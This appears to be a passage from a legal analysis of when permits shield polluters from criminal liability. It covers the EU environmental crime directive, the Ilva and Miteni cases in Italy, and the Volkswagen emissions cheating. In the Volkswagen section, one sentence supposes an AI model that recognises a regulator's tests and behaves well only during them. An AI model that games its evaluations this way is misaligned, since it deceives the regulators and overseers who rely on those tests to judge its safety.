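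A paper mill on the same river keeps its protection. The authority forgot to publish the mill's application, though the law required it, and set a limit for organic waste that some experts think too generous and others defend. A neighbour sues, and a court annuls the permit. The missing publication is a procedural error, and the limit may be unwise but is not an obvious breach, because qualified experts disagree about it. The mill's managers should be safe from prosecution for discharges before the annulment, but they need a new permit to continue.

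Petzsche and Bohn think the exception would also cover permits so old that they no longer match current technology or law. They are probably right where a later statute plainly overrides a limit in the permit. Their view is more doubtful where the permit has merely fallen behind good practice, because the exception requires a breach of legal requirements. If the statute requires operators to keep up with the state of the art, much depends on how far behind the permit is and how easy the current standard is to identify.

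### Why fraud is hard to prove

The fraud exception is the less controversial of the two, but Faure doubts that investigators can often prove fraud. In the plating case, the prosecutor has an original report, an altered copy and an official who is willing to testify. Without any of these, the case would be much weaker.

Permit applications contain predictions about river flow, production and equipment performance. These can be wrong without anyone having lied, and a company whose prediction fails will say that it made an honest mistake. The prosecutor has to show what the managers knew when they signed, and most of that evidence is inside the company. The prosecutor must also show that the deceit produced the permit, but officials may be reluctant to say that they would have decided differently if that reveals how little they checked.

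Bribery is harder still, because both parties are guilty and neither has a reason to report it. The EEB, a network of European environmental groups, cites a Europol estimate that at least 60 per cent of criminal networks engage in corruption. The EEB also alleges that permits for the Barroso mining sites in Portugal were paid for with bribes.

The directive allows states to give lighter sentences to offenders who supply information the authorities could not otherwise have obtained. Petzsche and Bohn regret that the German bill includes no such special rule for environmental crime. The existing German rule for cooperating offenders covers only people whose own offence carries a raised minimum sentence, and many environmental offences do not carry one. The bill would, however, allow investigators to intercept communications in certain serious environmental cases.

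Such proof problems are one reason Faure expects the manifest-breach exception to matter more in practice. A prosecutor who relies on it can start by comparing the permit with the law, and the state has both.

### Whether the directive creates an autonomous crime

Faure and Close disagree about whether the manifest-breach exception creates an autonomous offence or leaves administrative dependence in place. Pereira's account partly supports Close's narrower reading, since all the offences remain closely tied to breaches of other EU environmental laws. O'Meara (2025), in *The European Union, Environmental Crime and Ecocide*, thinks the change could be very important for permit holders but stresses that much depends on how member states implement it.

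Part of the disagreement is about what "autonomous" means. Under the old rule, the authority's decision was decisive, so even a plainly illegal permit protected its holder. Under the new rule, a criminal court can examine the legislation behind a permit, but it still needs to find legislation that the permit contradicts. Section 330a of the German Code requires no such breach, so it is autonomous in a much stronger sense.

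The exception therefore applies when an authority ignores clear rules, and has little effect where rules are missing. If no legislation limits a chemical, a permit that allows it may not breach anything, so the Italian trial over the Miteni plant, covered later, raises a different problem. The directive does not apply to AI, but a similar rule for AI approvals would have the same limit. A court could disregard an approval that ignored a specific statutory ban, but if the statute required only "appropriate" safety measures, the prosecutor could rarely show that an approval obviously broke it.

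Petzsche and Bohn also defend the exception on human rights grounds. The European Court of Human Rights has held that states must protect people from severe pollution, and they cite judgments against Russia and Ukraine in which the court found a violation even though the polluter had followed its permit. Because these judgments concern the state's duty to protect its residents, they do not establish that the plant's managers committed a crime, but they weaken the argument that an authority's approval should be conclusive.

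### The legality objection

The strongest objection to the exception comes from the legality principle for criminal law in Article 103(2) of the German constitution. The directive does not specify how large a breach must be to count as substantial, or to whom it must be obvious. A breach that is obvious to a specialist in EU water law may not be obvious to a plant manager, or even to a general lawyer.

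*The Revised EU Environmental Crime Directive* describes a Swedish case that shows how strictly a court may read criminal rules that come from EU law. A trader had sold coyote skins labelled "wolfskin". Wolves are a protected species, but coyotes are not. The English version of the EU rule also covers goods that merely appear from their label to come from a protected species, while the Swedish version lacks the word "appear". The Swedish Supreme Court acquitted the trader because the Swedish text did not make the conduct clearly punishable. A defendant charged under the phrase "manifest breach" could similarly argue that the phrase does not make clear which conduct is punishable.

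Faure accepts that the directive's terms are vague and that member states cannot simply copy them. He wants national legislatures to turn them into a workable definition that satisfies the legality principle. According to Petzsche and Bohn, he has suggested that liability could arise where a permit in effect leads to a violation of human rights. That would help in cases of serious harm to people, but it would replace the directive's disputed terms with a standard that is also disputed.

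VRB (2026), a German industry association, argued in its comments on the ministry's draft that a developer's criminal liability cannot rest on the authority's mistakes, such as wrongly skipping an environmental impact assessment. Recital 10 excludes most errors of that kind because they are procedural. But the objection has some force in the mercury case, where the manager's liability depends on an official's mistake. The best reply is that the manager is to blame for using a permit he knew was illegal.

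Petzsche and Bohn would write this reply into the law by confining liability to people who know of the manifest breach, excluding those who merely suspect it or are grossly negligent. This would remove most of the unfairness, because a company that believes its authority has read the law correctly, as the Pennsylvania chemical company said it did in 1970, would not be liable. But the limit would give managers a reason not to ask their lawyers, and it may conflict with the directive, which requires most of its offences to cover serious negligence.

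### Transposition and the first national rules

A directive binds the member states and cannot by itself make anyone criminally liable. Each state had to put this directive into national law (transpose it) by 21 May 2026. In the summer of 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission takes action to ensure complete and timely transposition of EU directives*, the Commission sent letters of formal notice to 23 of the 25 states bound by the directive, because they had not notified it of full transposition. Bulgaria and Italy received no letter, but this does not show that the Commission has approved the wording of their exceptions.

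States were also late to transpose the 2008 directive. O'Meara reports that only seven had successfully transposed its much shorter list of offences by 2020. On 15 September 2026, lawyers, officials and campaigners in Austria were still discussing how to transpose the new directive. According to APA-OTS's *Brennpunkt EUmweltstrafrecht* (2026), a justice ministry official said the challenges included having enough staff, assigning responsibilities clearly and properly balancing the EU requirements with national criminal law.

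The German government sent its bill to parliament on 26 May 2026, five days after the deadline, and the bill was still pending in July. It keeps the abuse clause, which Petzsche and Bohn consider close enough to the directive's fraud exception because courts can interpret any differences in wording in line with the directive. But it contains no rule on manifest breach. The government argues that section 44 of the Administrative Procedure Act already covers such cases by making the most seriously flawed permits void.

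Petzsche and Bohn doubt that this is enough. The directive requires a substantial breach, whereas section 44 requires a particularly serious error, and German administrative courts start from the presumption that official decisions are valid. In the mercury case, a German court could find the renewal unlawful but not void, and would then acquit the manager. A void permit also has no effect for any purpose, while the directive only requires criminal law to disregard the permit. A judge who hesitates to close a plant by declaring its permit void might be willing to disregard the permit in a single prosecution, but section 44 does not allow this.

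Other German scholars disagree. Michael Kubiciel, who gave evidence to the parliamentary committee, is among those who consider the reference to section 44 sufficient. Petzsche and Bohn would prefer an explicit clause in either the Criminal Code or the Administrative Procedure Act, though they doubt that the Commission would sue Germany over this point alone.

The conflict is more direct in Sweden. Its Environmental Code provides that nobody is liable for the main environmental crime if the competent authority authorised the activity. Read literally, this protects even the holder of a manifestly illegal permit. Swedish law therefore needs an exception for such permits, whereas German courts can at least try to find one in section 44.

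The new exceptions can apply only to conduct after a state's own law is in force, and pollution cases often take years to reach judgment. Countries outside the EU may face similar questions. Sina (2026), in *Die EU-Umweltstrafrechtsrichtlinie*, notes that the Council of Europe, whose members include non-EU states such as Switzerland, adopted a convention on environmental crime in 2025 that draws on the directive.

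## The Ilva steelworks in Taranto: immunity for following a government plan

German and EU criminal law let a court disregard some permits. Italy did the opposite for the Ilva steelworks in the southern port of Taranto. In 2015 the government decreed that the people running the plant could not face prosecution for carrying out an official environmental plan. Italians call this immunity the *scudo penale*, or criminal shield. Parliament let it lapse in 2019, and the government revived it in 2023.

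### The plant and the 2012 seizure

The steelworks has operated since 1965 in a town of about 200,000 people, according to the European Court of Human Rights' summary of *Cordella and Others v. Italy* (2019), a case that residents brought. It covers about 1,500 hectares and employed some 11,000 people in 2019. The main stages of steelmaking take place in the "hot area", which includes the coke ovens and blast furnaces.

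The court's press release, *The Italian authorities failed to protect the applicants* (2019), cites a 2012 study that found a causal link between carcinogens from the plant and tumours of the lungs and pleura, as well as heart and circulatory disease. It also cites a 2016 study that linked the plant's fine dust and sulphur dioxide to higher mortality from cancer and from kidney and cardiovascular disease. Studies like these compare whole populations. They can show that the plant makes people ill, but they can rarely show which patients would have stayed healthy without it, as a homicide charge requires.

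In July 2012 a Taranto judge seized parts of the hot area and banned their use. Prosecutors accused members of the Riva family, who owned the plant, and some of its managers of causing an environmental disaster and poisoning water and soil. Within months the government issued a decree that let production continue despite the seizure, as long as the plant met the conditions of its newly revised environmental permit. According to Pagella Politica's *Come si è arrivati allo stop alla produzione dell'ex Ilva* (2026), the Constitutional Court upheld the decree in 2013 because no fundamental right automatically overrides the others, so the legislature could weigh jobs against health if it did not sacrifice either excessively.

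### The trial of the former owners

The case against the Rivas became known as *Ambiente Svenduto*, roughly "the environment sold off". It began when tests arranged by Peacelink, a campaign group, found PCBs and dioxin in pecorino from a farm in the neighbouring town of Statte, according to Il Post's *"Ambiente svenduto" e le altre inchieste giudiziarie sull'ex Ilva di Taranto* (2026). The trial concerns the running of the plant from 1995 to 2012. Investigators looked into the pollution and into alleged pressure on ARPA Puglia, the regional environmental agency, to soften or hide its pollution data.

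If a company can influence the data that officials use to set its permit, the permit is poor evidence of due care.

In May 2021 a Taranto court convicted 26 people, including former owners and managers. An appeal court annulled the convictions in 2024 because two justices of the peace were among those claiming damages in the trial, which created a potential conflict of interest. The case moved to Potenza, where it restarted from the beginning in April 2026. The judges ended the proceedings against 15 people, including the former regional president Nichi Vendola, because the time limit for prosecution had run out.

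In November 2026 Il Post counted 18 remaining defendants, among them Fabio and Nicola Riva and three companies. The Potenza court had already excluded one company, Riva Forni Elettrici, in June. Its lawyers had argued that it could not be held responsible for events from before it existed, according to the defence statement reproduced in *Riva forni elettrici esce dal processo "Ambiente svenduto" ex Ilva* (Quero, 2026). Fourteen years after the seizure, there is no final judgment on whether the Rivas committed these crimes.

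The 2015 immunity does not affect this trial, because it protects only people who ran the plant after the state took control of it from the Rivas.

### What the 2015 decree covered

The government put the plant under a commissioner in 2013 because Ilva had repeatedly broken its environmental permit. In March 2014 it approved an environmental plan for upgrading the plant and cleaning up the site in stages, without stopping production. A January 2015 decree placed Ilva in extraordinary administration, a procedure for large companies in crisis, and created the immunity.

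*La (perenne) crisi dell'Ilva e il c.d. scudo penale* (Zirulia, 2019) describes the immunity, which protected the commissioner and the commissioner's delegates. They could not be held criminally or administratively liable for conduct that implemented the plan, because the decree treated that conduct as compliance with the best preventive rules on the environment, public health and workplace safety. A 2016 decree extended the protection to whoever leased or bought the plant. A later version, which Penco (2020) quotes, covered only conduct that kept to the plan's deadlines and methods.

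Suppose the plan gives the plant three years to replace the filters on an old coke oven. The commissioner keeps the oven running in the meantime, as the plan allows, and its dust makes people nearby ill. The commissioner is immune. But if the commissioner also dumps waste oil in a way the plan does not provide for, a prosecutor can bring charges over the oil.

Zirulia describes the clause as a kind of presumption of diligence. Compliance with official rules is normally only evidence of due care, but the 2015 clause, read literally, made it conclusive. A commissioner who learned from a new study that the plan was failing could keep following it and still count as careful. Zirulia thinks this could create intolerable pockets of impunity and suggests letting prosecutors rebut the presumption by showing that the operator foresaw, or should have foreseen, that the official precautions would not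 achieve the intended level of safety. Ruggiero (2020) is more critical, objecting that such a regime treats harm to human life as a side effect of conduct that the law has declared careful.

In February 2019 a Taranto judge asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the immunity. The judge was handling a case about alleged offences from 2014 to 2017, when commissioners ran the plant, and concluded that the immunity would force the case to close. Zirulia, in *Alla Corte Costituzionale una nuova questione Ilva*, lists the constitutional articles the judge invoked, including those on the right to health, prosecutors' duty to prosecute, and equality, since no other Italian business had this protection. The Constitutional Court never ruled on the question. By October 2019 the government had changed the immunity clause, and the court sent the case back to the judge for reassessment.

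### ArcelorMittal's announced withdrawal

In June 2017 the steelmaker ArcelorMittal agreed to lease the plant and later buy it for €1.8 billion, and it took over operations in November 2018. In April 2019, during the European election campaign, the government limited the immunity to environmental rules and set it to end on 6 September 2019. Three days before that date, the government extended the lessee's protection until 2023 by another decree.

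An Italian government decree lapses unless parliament converts it into law within sixty days. Parliament converted this one on 2 November but deleted the extension. Two days later ArcelorMittal's Italian subsidiary announced that it was withdrawing from the contract, citing the loss of legal protection as a principal reason.

According to Zirulia, the announcement reportedly led Taranto prosecutors to open a new inquiry into a possible crime against the national economy, after a complaint by Ilva's commissioners.

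### Whether a buyer needed immunity

Supporters of the immunity argued that nobody would take over an old and polluting steelworks if that meant being prosecuted for damage earlier owners had caused. They said that without a new operator the plant would close, thousands of people would lose their jobs, and no company would pay for the clean-up.

Zirulia replies that a new operator does not need immunity for inherited pollution. If residents fall ill in 2020 because of dust from the 1990s, the company that arrived in 2018 did not cause the illness, and ordinary criminal law already protects its managers. The clause's wording supports this reply, because it covered the conduct of people carrying out the plan and did not mention earlier owners.

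A better argument for the immunity is that even an operator who followed the plan exactly might cause new injuries, because the plan kept an outdated plant running during years of repairs. Zirulia points out that Italian courts often find negligence in such cases. In 2018 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court of appeal, held that an employer who had obeyed every safety rule in force could still be guilty of negligent homicide for not taking further precautions against a foreseeable risk. A buyer who had read that judgment had good reason to fear prosecution even if it followed the plan, and Zirulia finds the legislature's wish to protect buyers at least understandable. Zirulia would prefer a general rule for all dangerous but authorised activities, under which public authorities, rather than criminal judges, would decide when a tolerated risk has become unacceptable.

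ArcelorMittal's conduct only weakly supports the claim that the immunity was decisive. The company argued that it could not perform the contract even if parliament restored the protection, because it expected to have to shut down a blast furnace where flames and molten iron had killed a worker in 2015. Falling demand for steel had also made the deal less attractive. The company did not leave in 2019 but stayed on without the immunity, with the state investment agency Invitalia as a fellow shareholder from 2021, until the government put the operating company into extraordinary administration in 2024. Public money seems to have helped keep the company in Taranto, as supporters had expected the immunity to do.

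More recent bidders have worried about other legal risks. In 2026 the investment fund Flacks made its commitments conditional on the effects of a Milan civil court's order against the plant, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. In August, after an appeal court had upheld a shutdown of the hot area, the industry minister still reported two binding offers, according to the same newspaper. One came from Jindal, which had revised its bid to account for the ruling. These bids do not show what buyers would do without criminal immunity, because the government had already restored it.

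### The shield of 2023

A decree of January 2023, which parliament converted into law that March, contains two immunities. The first revived the 2015 immunity until the environmental plan expired, then due on 23 August 2023. The second has no end date and covers anyone who carries out an official measure that allows a plant of strategic national interest to keep operating. Such a person is not punishable for acts that result from obeying the measure's protective requirements. In January 2023 the Taranto steelworks was the only plant the government had declared strategic under the relevant law.

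The second shield is broader than the version of the old one that lapsed in 2019. It can apply to any crime, including one against workers' safety, and to any employee, but it does not remove administrative liability. Someone who obeys requirements meant to protect health should not normally harm anyone's health, so the clause is useful only when the requirements are inadequate. If the permit prescribes a filter that turns out to let too much dust through, the clause would protect a manager who installed and maintained it from a charge of negligence. It probably would not protect a manager who knew that the filter was failing and did nothing. Verdolini (2023) discusses the constitutional concerns that the new shield raises.

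The shield was still a political issue in late 2025, when a dossier by Deputati PD, the opposition Democratic Party's group in the lower house, criticised the government for relieving the plant's commissioners of responsibility. The shield does not stop investigations. After burning coal escaped from a blast furnace in May 2025, prosecutors seized the furnace and placed three managers under investigation. The shield would help them only if the accident resulted from following the permit, which is hard to argue for an accident of this kind.

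### An immunity with a movable deadline

When the Constitutional Court approved continued production in 2013, the work was due to finish by 31 July 2015. The government later moved the deadline to August 2023. According to the Camera dei deputati, the lower house of parliament, one paragraph of the 2016 decree both allowed another eighteen months to carry out the plan and extended the immunity to a lessee or buyer. Bidders could also propose changes to the plan and ask for more time. In 2017 the government approved the changes proposed by ArcelorMittal's subsidiary, so the company helped write the conditions of its own immunity.

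A conditional immunity gives an operator a reason to finish the work on time only if missing a deadline ends the protection. In Taranto the state extended the deadlines, so work that was late under the old plan was on time under the new one. The state was also a poor judge of the delays, because it had appointed the commissioners whom the immunity protected and it wanted the plant to stay open. The immunity cannot explain all the delay, since the plant was already failing to carry out required measures in 2012 and the company had run out of money. But the immunity removed the threat of prosecution, one of the few pressures on the plant that did not depend on the government.

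In 2018 the Constitutional Court struck down a law that had allowed the blast furnace to keep operating after the worker's death. The court objected that the law let the employer under investigation write its own safety plan, whereas officials had set the environmental conditions in the 2013 case. Who writes the rules will also matter for an Illinois bill that would exempt compliant AI developers from liability.

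In *Cordella*, the European Court of Human Rights found in January 2019 that Italy had violated the right to private life of 161 residents by failing to protect them from the pollution. The judges criticised Italy for postponing the plan to 2023 and for granting immunity to the commissioner and the future buyer. They called for the clean-up to proceed as quickly as possible, but they did not hold that the immunity alone breached the European Convention on Human Rights, and they ordered no prosecutions. In 2022 the court ruled against Italy again because the risks had continued.

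In case C-626/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that authorities must assess effects on human health before they grant or review a plant's permit, and must consider pollutants they initially overlooked (*The operation of the Ilva steelworks must be suspended*, 2024). If a plant seriously threatens health or the environment, authorities cannot keep extending the deadline for protective measures, and the plant must stop operating. The operator, Acciaierie d'Italia, replied that the ruling concerned the situation in 2013, which large investments had since mostly put right (*EU Court ruling on facts no longer relevant*, 2024).

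The case returned to Milan, where residents had sued to stop the pollution. They did not have to prove a crime, so the criminal shield did not block their suit. In July 2025 the environment ministry had issued a new permit allowing steel production until 2037. In February 2026 the Milan court found that parts of it broke EU law because some protective measures had no precise deadlines, and ordered the hot area to stop in August unless the companies obtained a revised permit. An appeal court also ordered a stop in July, and the Court of Cassation confirmed it on 29 October. Teleborsa's *Ex Ilva, Cassazione conferma stop* (2026) reports the court's view that the right to work cannot be set against health.

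The hot area shut down in early November 2026, and production can resume only if the plant meets the appeal court's environmental conditions. The main reason for the shutdown was asbestos. The judges said the operators should have removed all of it by August 2023, the plan's final deadline. The plant still contained 2,140 tonnes, according to Euronews' *Ex Ilva, Cassazione conferma lo stop* (2026).

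## The Miteni chemical plant in Trissino: convictions for pollutants that had no limit

At Taranto, officials knew about the dust and set deadlines for reducing it. Around Trissino, near Vicenza in north-east Italy, the authorities for decades set no limit on some of the chemicals leaking from the Miteni plant into the groundwater, because they did not know the chemicals were there. In June 2025 a Vicenza court still convicted eleven former executives of offences that included intentionally poisoning water.

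### From the factory to the tap

PFAS are a family of more than 4,700 synthetic chemicals with carbon-fluorine bonds. Only incineration above 800 degrees breaks these bonds, according to *Relazione sulla diffusione delle sostanze perfluoroalchiliche* (Vignaroli, Braga and Zolezzi, 2022), the report of a parliamentary inquiry. Manufacturers use PFAS in non-stick pans, waterproof clothing and pizza boxes because they repel water and grease. PFAS also spread easily in water and stay in the body. PFOA, one of the main PFAS that Miteni made, has a half-life of almost four years in human blood. Researchers have linked PFAS to hormonal disruption, weakened immunity and cancer.

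A research company owned by the Marzotto textile family started making PFAS near Trissino in the 1960s to waterproof fabrics. The plant stands where surface water seeps down into an aquifer. Waste buried under the site and leaks from the equipment contaminated the soil. The water table can rise and fall by 10 to 15 metres, and each rise washes more PFAS out of the soil. The groundwater carries the chemicals south to wells that supply waterworks in the provinces of Vicenza, Verona and Padua.

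Researchers at Italy's National Research Council traced the contamination to Miteni in March 2013. Vignaroli and colleagues put the affected population at about 250,000, while L'Indipendente's *PFAS in Veneto, sentenza storica* (2025) puts it at more than 350,000.

### What the company knew

Mitsubishi Corporation, the Japanese trading house, was a minority shareholder in Miteni until 1997 and then its main owner until 2009. A 2018 Camera dei deputati inquiry report lists consultants' environmental studies from those years. In 1990 consultants found contaminated soil across the area they examined. In 1996 the consultancy ERM, assessing the plant for Mitsubishi before the takeover, blamed the contamination on waste that the earlier operator had buried. Both studies were mainly about benzotrifluorides, another group of fluorinated chemicals made on the site. According to the inquiry, the company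 knew about PFAS in the ground from 2008.

In 2004 ERM advised Miteni to prepare a hydraulic barrier as soon as possible. Such a barrier is a row of wells that pump out contaminated groundwater before it leaves the site. Miteni built one in 2005 but told the public works office only that it was making a "non-substantial" change to its industrial water supply. Technicians from ARPAV, the regional environment agency, came that year to seal a meter and did not notice the barrier, although an ERM photograph from July 2005 shows a sign naming it.

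In November 2008 Mitsubishi executives asked ERM what it would cost to demolish the plant and clean up the land. The estimates ranged from €17.5 million to €24.5 million. Three months later Mitsubishi sold Miteni for one euro to International Chemical Investors Group (ICIG), based in Luxembourg, although Miteni's accounts valued the business at €15 million. A further study in September 2009 found that the barrier was not containing the pollution.

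Miteni gave none of these studies to the authorities. According to the inquiry, Italian law had required companies to report contaminated sites since 1997, and ERM had reminded Miteni of this duty. Miteni did not report the contamination until July 2013, four months after the researchers had identified its plant as the source, and it blamed a 1976 accident under the previous operator. Investigators found the 2008 emails when they searched ERM's Milan offices in 2017.

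Prosecutors also investigated ARPAV officials, one of them on suspicion of warning Miteni about inspections. They found negligent or superficial conduct but no evidence of intent, and a judge closed the case in February 2020.

### What the permits and the rules said

For most of this period, no PFAS limit applied to Miteni. Italy had no national limits on discharging PFAS into rivers or sewers, so provincial permit offices had to decide case by case, according to a Regione Piemonte document. The Veneto region set its own discharge limits after the 2013 discovery. In July 2016 a national decree set groundwater thresholds for five PFAS, and the region adopted drinking-water limits in 2017. ARPAV (2017) was still waiting for the environment ministry to set formal clean-up thresholds for all twelve PFAS it was tracking.

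ARPAV identifies the plant's environmental permit as decree no. 59, which the region issued on 30 July 2014, more than a year after the discovery. By then Miteni had stopped making PFOA. The permit allowed it to recover GenX, a substitute for PFOA, from hazardous waste that the chemical company Chemours sent from the Netherlands. It also covered production of another newer PFAS, cC6O4. Both chemicals later turned up in the groundwater.

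Ofcs Report describes the inquiry's view in 2017 that PFAS already belonged to a class of chemicals listed as hazardous in the 2006 environmental code. If so, Miteni had a legal warning about PFAS even though the law set no numerical limits for them.

### The charges and the verdict

The April 2021 committal order, as summarised by the Camera dei deputati, sent the defendants to trial on four main counts. The first two were poisoning water meant for human consumption (article 439 of the Penal Code) and causing a disaster that endangered the public (article 434), both for conduct up to 23 July 2013. The third was environmental pollution with GenX and cC6O4 from 29 May 2015 until Miteni's bankruptcy on 9 November 2018. The fourth was bankruptcy fraud, because managers had allegedly kept the clean-up costs out of the accounts.

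On 26 June 2025 the court convicted eleven of the fifteen defendants and acquitted four. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *PFAS Contamination Case in Veneto* reports sentences ranging from two years and eight months to seventeen years and six months, 141 years in total. Prosecutors had asked for 121 years and, according to Renewable Matter, had sought convictions for only nine people. Three of the eleven were Japanese nationals, and The Japan Times (2025) reports that two received sixteen years and the third eleven.

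The court also awarded more than €75 million in damages, most of it to the environment ministry. Mitsubishi and ICIG were not on trial for a crime, but Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the court held both liable for the damage along with the individuals.

The convictions are not final. Peters & Peters' *Executives sentenced to up to 17 years imprisonment in Italy* stresses that this was a first-instance judgment, and an appeal court can overturn it, as one did with the first Ilva convictions. Telenuovo's *Class action per il risarcimento da Pfas e per la bonifica*, a November 2026 report on a class action that campaigners announced for everyone exposed, mentions the 2025 convictions but no later ruling.

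### The defence that no rule was broken

The defendants argued that no Italian law regulated PFAS at the time and that the technology to detect them was unavailable, according to Taft's *Italian Court Sentences 11 Over Crimes Related to PFAS Contamination*. In a separate administrative case over who should pay for the clean-up, Mitsubishi had also pointed to the lack of legal limits. L'Indipendente (2024) reports that the judges answered that the compounds had long been under scientific scrutiny. They held every company that had successively controlled the plant responsible.

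Prosecutors had not charged anyone with exceeding a limit, a charge to which the lack of a limit would be a complete defence. The minimum sentence under Article 439 for poisoning water meant for consumption is fifteen years in prison. Like section 330a of the German Code, the article does not mention permits or limits, and it does not list poisons. A prosecutor has to prove that the water became dangerous and that the defendant was at fault, regardless of the regulations.

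The argument about technology is stronger for the early years than for the later ones. Miteni's consultants had found PFAS in the groundwater before ARPAV's laboratories began testing for them in mid-2013. An executive who left in 2000 could reasonably say that nobody had measured PFAS there, but one who had read the 2008 and 2009 studies could not.

The two older charges also required intent. Nobody suggested that the managers wanted to make people ill, but Italian law treats a result as intended if the person foresaw it as a real possibility and accepted it. The sentence depends heavily on whether managers accepted a risk or carelessly ignored it. In the case reviewed in the Corte di Cassazione's *Sentenza n.13843* (2020), about groundwater under the Spinetta Marengo chemical plant in Piedmont, the trial court had replaced the poisoning charge with negligent disaster under article 449,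 which carries one to five years.

Miteni built a barrier to stop pollution spreading but described it as a change to its water supply. This helps to prove intent, because it suggests that somebody in the company knew the pollution mattered. Prosecutors still had to link that knowledge to each defendant.

### Was the punishment retroactive?

The Italian constitution allows punishment only under a law that was in force when the person acted. Articles 434 and 439 have been in the Penal Code since 1930, so the court did not apply a new crime to old conduct. The articles can cover PFAS even though these chemicals were developed later. Someone who poured a newly invented pesticide into a village well in 1935 would have been guilty of poisoning even if no official had heard of the product.

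Parliament created the offence of environmental pollution in 2015, and prosecutors applied it only from 29 May of that year. Vignaroli and colleagues thought prosecutors were too cautious in ending the older charges in July 2013, because buried waste continued to leach into the groundwater after PFOA production stopped.

Retroactivity is a more serious problem with the measurements. The 2015 offence requires "significant and measurable" deterioration of the water, but no environmental standard existed for GenX or cC6O4. The prosecution's experts therefore used a health value of 100 nanograms per litre proposed by the national health institute. The institute proposed that value in May 2019, six months after the plant had closed, so no manager could have complied with it.

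The best justification for using a threshold chosen afterwards is that the experts treated it as evidence of how bad the pollution was, and nobody accused the managers of exceeding it. The highest readings at the site were 45,000 nanograms for GenX and 68,000 for cC6O4, which would count as significant under almost any threshold. If the highest reading had been 150, the conviction would have depended on that threshold, and the defence would have had a strong objection.

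The same problem arises with the word "poisoning", because whether a substance is poisonous depends on the dose. The committal order described fairly modest health effects, such as higher cholesterol among people exposed to PFAS. Without an official limit, the judges had to decide how much PFOA made the water poisonous, and a manager could not have known in advance what amount they would choose. Miteni's managers did have some guidance, because ERM had derived limits by analogy with similar regulated chemicals and told the company that one of its wells exceeded such a limit in 2004. That limit, however, was for a benzotrifluoride, not PFOA.

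Article 434 is the most vulnerable to this kind of objection, since it was written mainly for building collapses and also punishes causing "another disaster" without defining the term. Italy's Constitutional Court rejected a challenge to its vagueness in 2008. A defendant can still point out that Parliament created a separate crime of environmental disaster in 2015, which suggests that article 434 was a poor fit for pollution. But the 2015 law expressly left article 434 in place, so Parliament at least did not think it was replacing an invalid offence.

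### An agency that accepts a risk and one that never hears of it

An agency may have set no limit for a substance because it saw no need for one or because it never considered the substance. If Miteni had sent the region its 2008 results, and the region's experts had judged the concentrations harmless and set no limit, the managers could have said that the competent authority had weighed the risk. Article 439 makes no exception for such a decision, but it would have been very hard to prove that the managers foresaw a poisoning that the region's experts had ruled out.

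The region made no such decision, because Miteni had withheld the studies. Miteni would also have failed the American disclosure test for unlisted pollutants. Whether a company disclosed what it knew will matter for AI developers where official standards lag behind their models' capabilities.

The region's failure to test the water earlier does little to excuse Miteni's managers. Miteni was publicly known to make PFAS, so a defence lawyer could fairly criticise officials for not testing long before 2013. But while officials could have suspected that PFAS were in the aquifer, the company had measurements and had taken steps to keep them private.

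GenX is a harder case because the region knew about it and had authorised Miteni to recover it from waste. But the permit did not allow Miteni to let it leak into the groundwater. Prosecutors at first thought that unforeseen equipment faults had caused the leak, which would make it negligence at most. Later evidence suggested that managers had learned of the leak, continued production and told nobody. Until they learned of it, they could say that they were doing what the region had approved. After that, they knew something the region had not known when it issued the permit, and they could have reported the leak so that it could reconsider the permit.

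## Volkswagen and Boeing: prosecution for deceiving the regulator

Miteni's managers kept their studies from the authorities, but the main charges against them concerned the water. American prosecutors, by contrast, charged Volkswagen and Boeing mainly with deceiving officials. Volkswagen had cheated on emissions tests, and Boeing had concealed a change to an airliner's flight controls. Neither company was charged over anyone's death, although two Boeing aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people.

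### How the cars recognised a test

In a laboratory emissions test, a car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds, and its steering wheel hardly moves. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that tracked the steering wheel's position, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the emission controls fully. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to forty times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the EPA's September 2015 notice of violation. Leaving the controls fully on would have used more fuel or more of the fluid that cleans the exhaust.

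In the United States, a car manufacturer needs an EPA certificate for each model year. It submits a description of the car and test results, most of which it produces itself. In the European Union, a type approval from one national authority is valid in every member state. Both systems ban software that switches off emission controls outside the test. Volkswagen put such software into about 11 million cars worldwide, and the authorities approved them because they passed the laboratory tests.

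Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by attaching portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen gave regulators false technical explanations for more than a year. It admitted to the software only when the EPA and California made clear they would not certify the 2016 models.

Volkswagen's EPA certificates did not protect it, because they covered only cars that matched its applications, and the applications had left out the software. In the EPA's view, the company had therefore been selling uncertified cars. A & G Coal lost its permit shield for selenium for a similar reason. An AI developer that trained a model to behave well only during a regulator's tests would be in a similar position. If the model had learned to recognise tests without anyone intending it, liability would depend on whether the developer noticed and what it then told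 the regulator.

### Volkswagen's guilty plea and the people convicted

Volkswagen pleaded guilty in March 2017 to three felonies: conspiracy to defraud the United States, commit wire fraud and violate the Clean Air Act; obstruction of justice; and importing goods by means of false statements (Justice Department, *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*). It paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and another $1.5 billion to settle civil claims over about 590,000 cars (Justice Department, *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*).

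Prosecutors also charged individuals. Oliver Schmidt, who had run Volkswagen's environmental office in Michigan, received seven years in prison. James Liang, an engineer who helped develop the software and cooperated with investigators, received forty months. Most of the other accused stayed in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States.

In Germany, prosecutors in Braunschweig imposed a regulatory fine of €1 billion on Volkswagen in 2018. In May 2025, a Braunschweig court convicted four former managers and engineers of fraud. It sentenced one to four and a half years in prison and another to two years and seven months, and gave the other two suspended sentences. The victims were car buyers, who had paid for cars they thought met the emissions rules.

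No one in these cases was punished for harming people's health. In 2015 Steven Barrett and colleagues at MIT and Harvard estimated that the extra pollution from the cars sold in the United States had caused about 59 early deaths. As at Taranto, nobody could tell from such an estimate which people had died because of the pollution, so a homicide charge would have had no named victim.

### What Boeing told one FAA office and not another

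Boeing began developing the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. Its larger engines made the nose pitch up during sharp turns at high speed. Passenger flights do not make such turns, but the aircraft had to handle them safely to be certified. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. At first MCAS could act only during these turns. Boeing later extended it to nearly the whole speed range, including the low speeds around take-off and landing.

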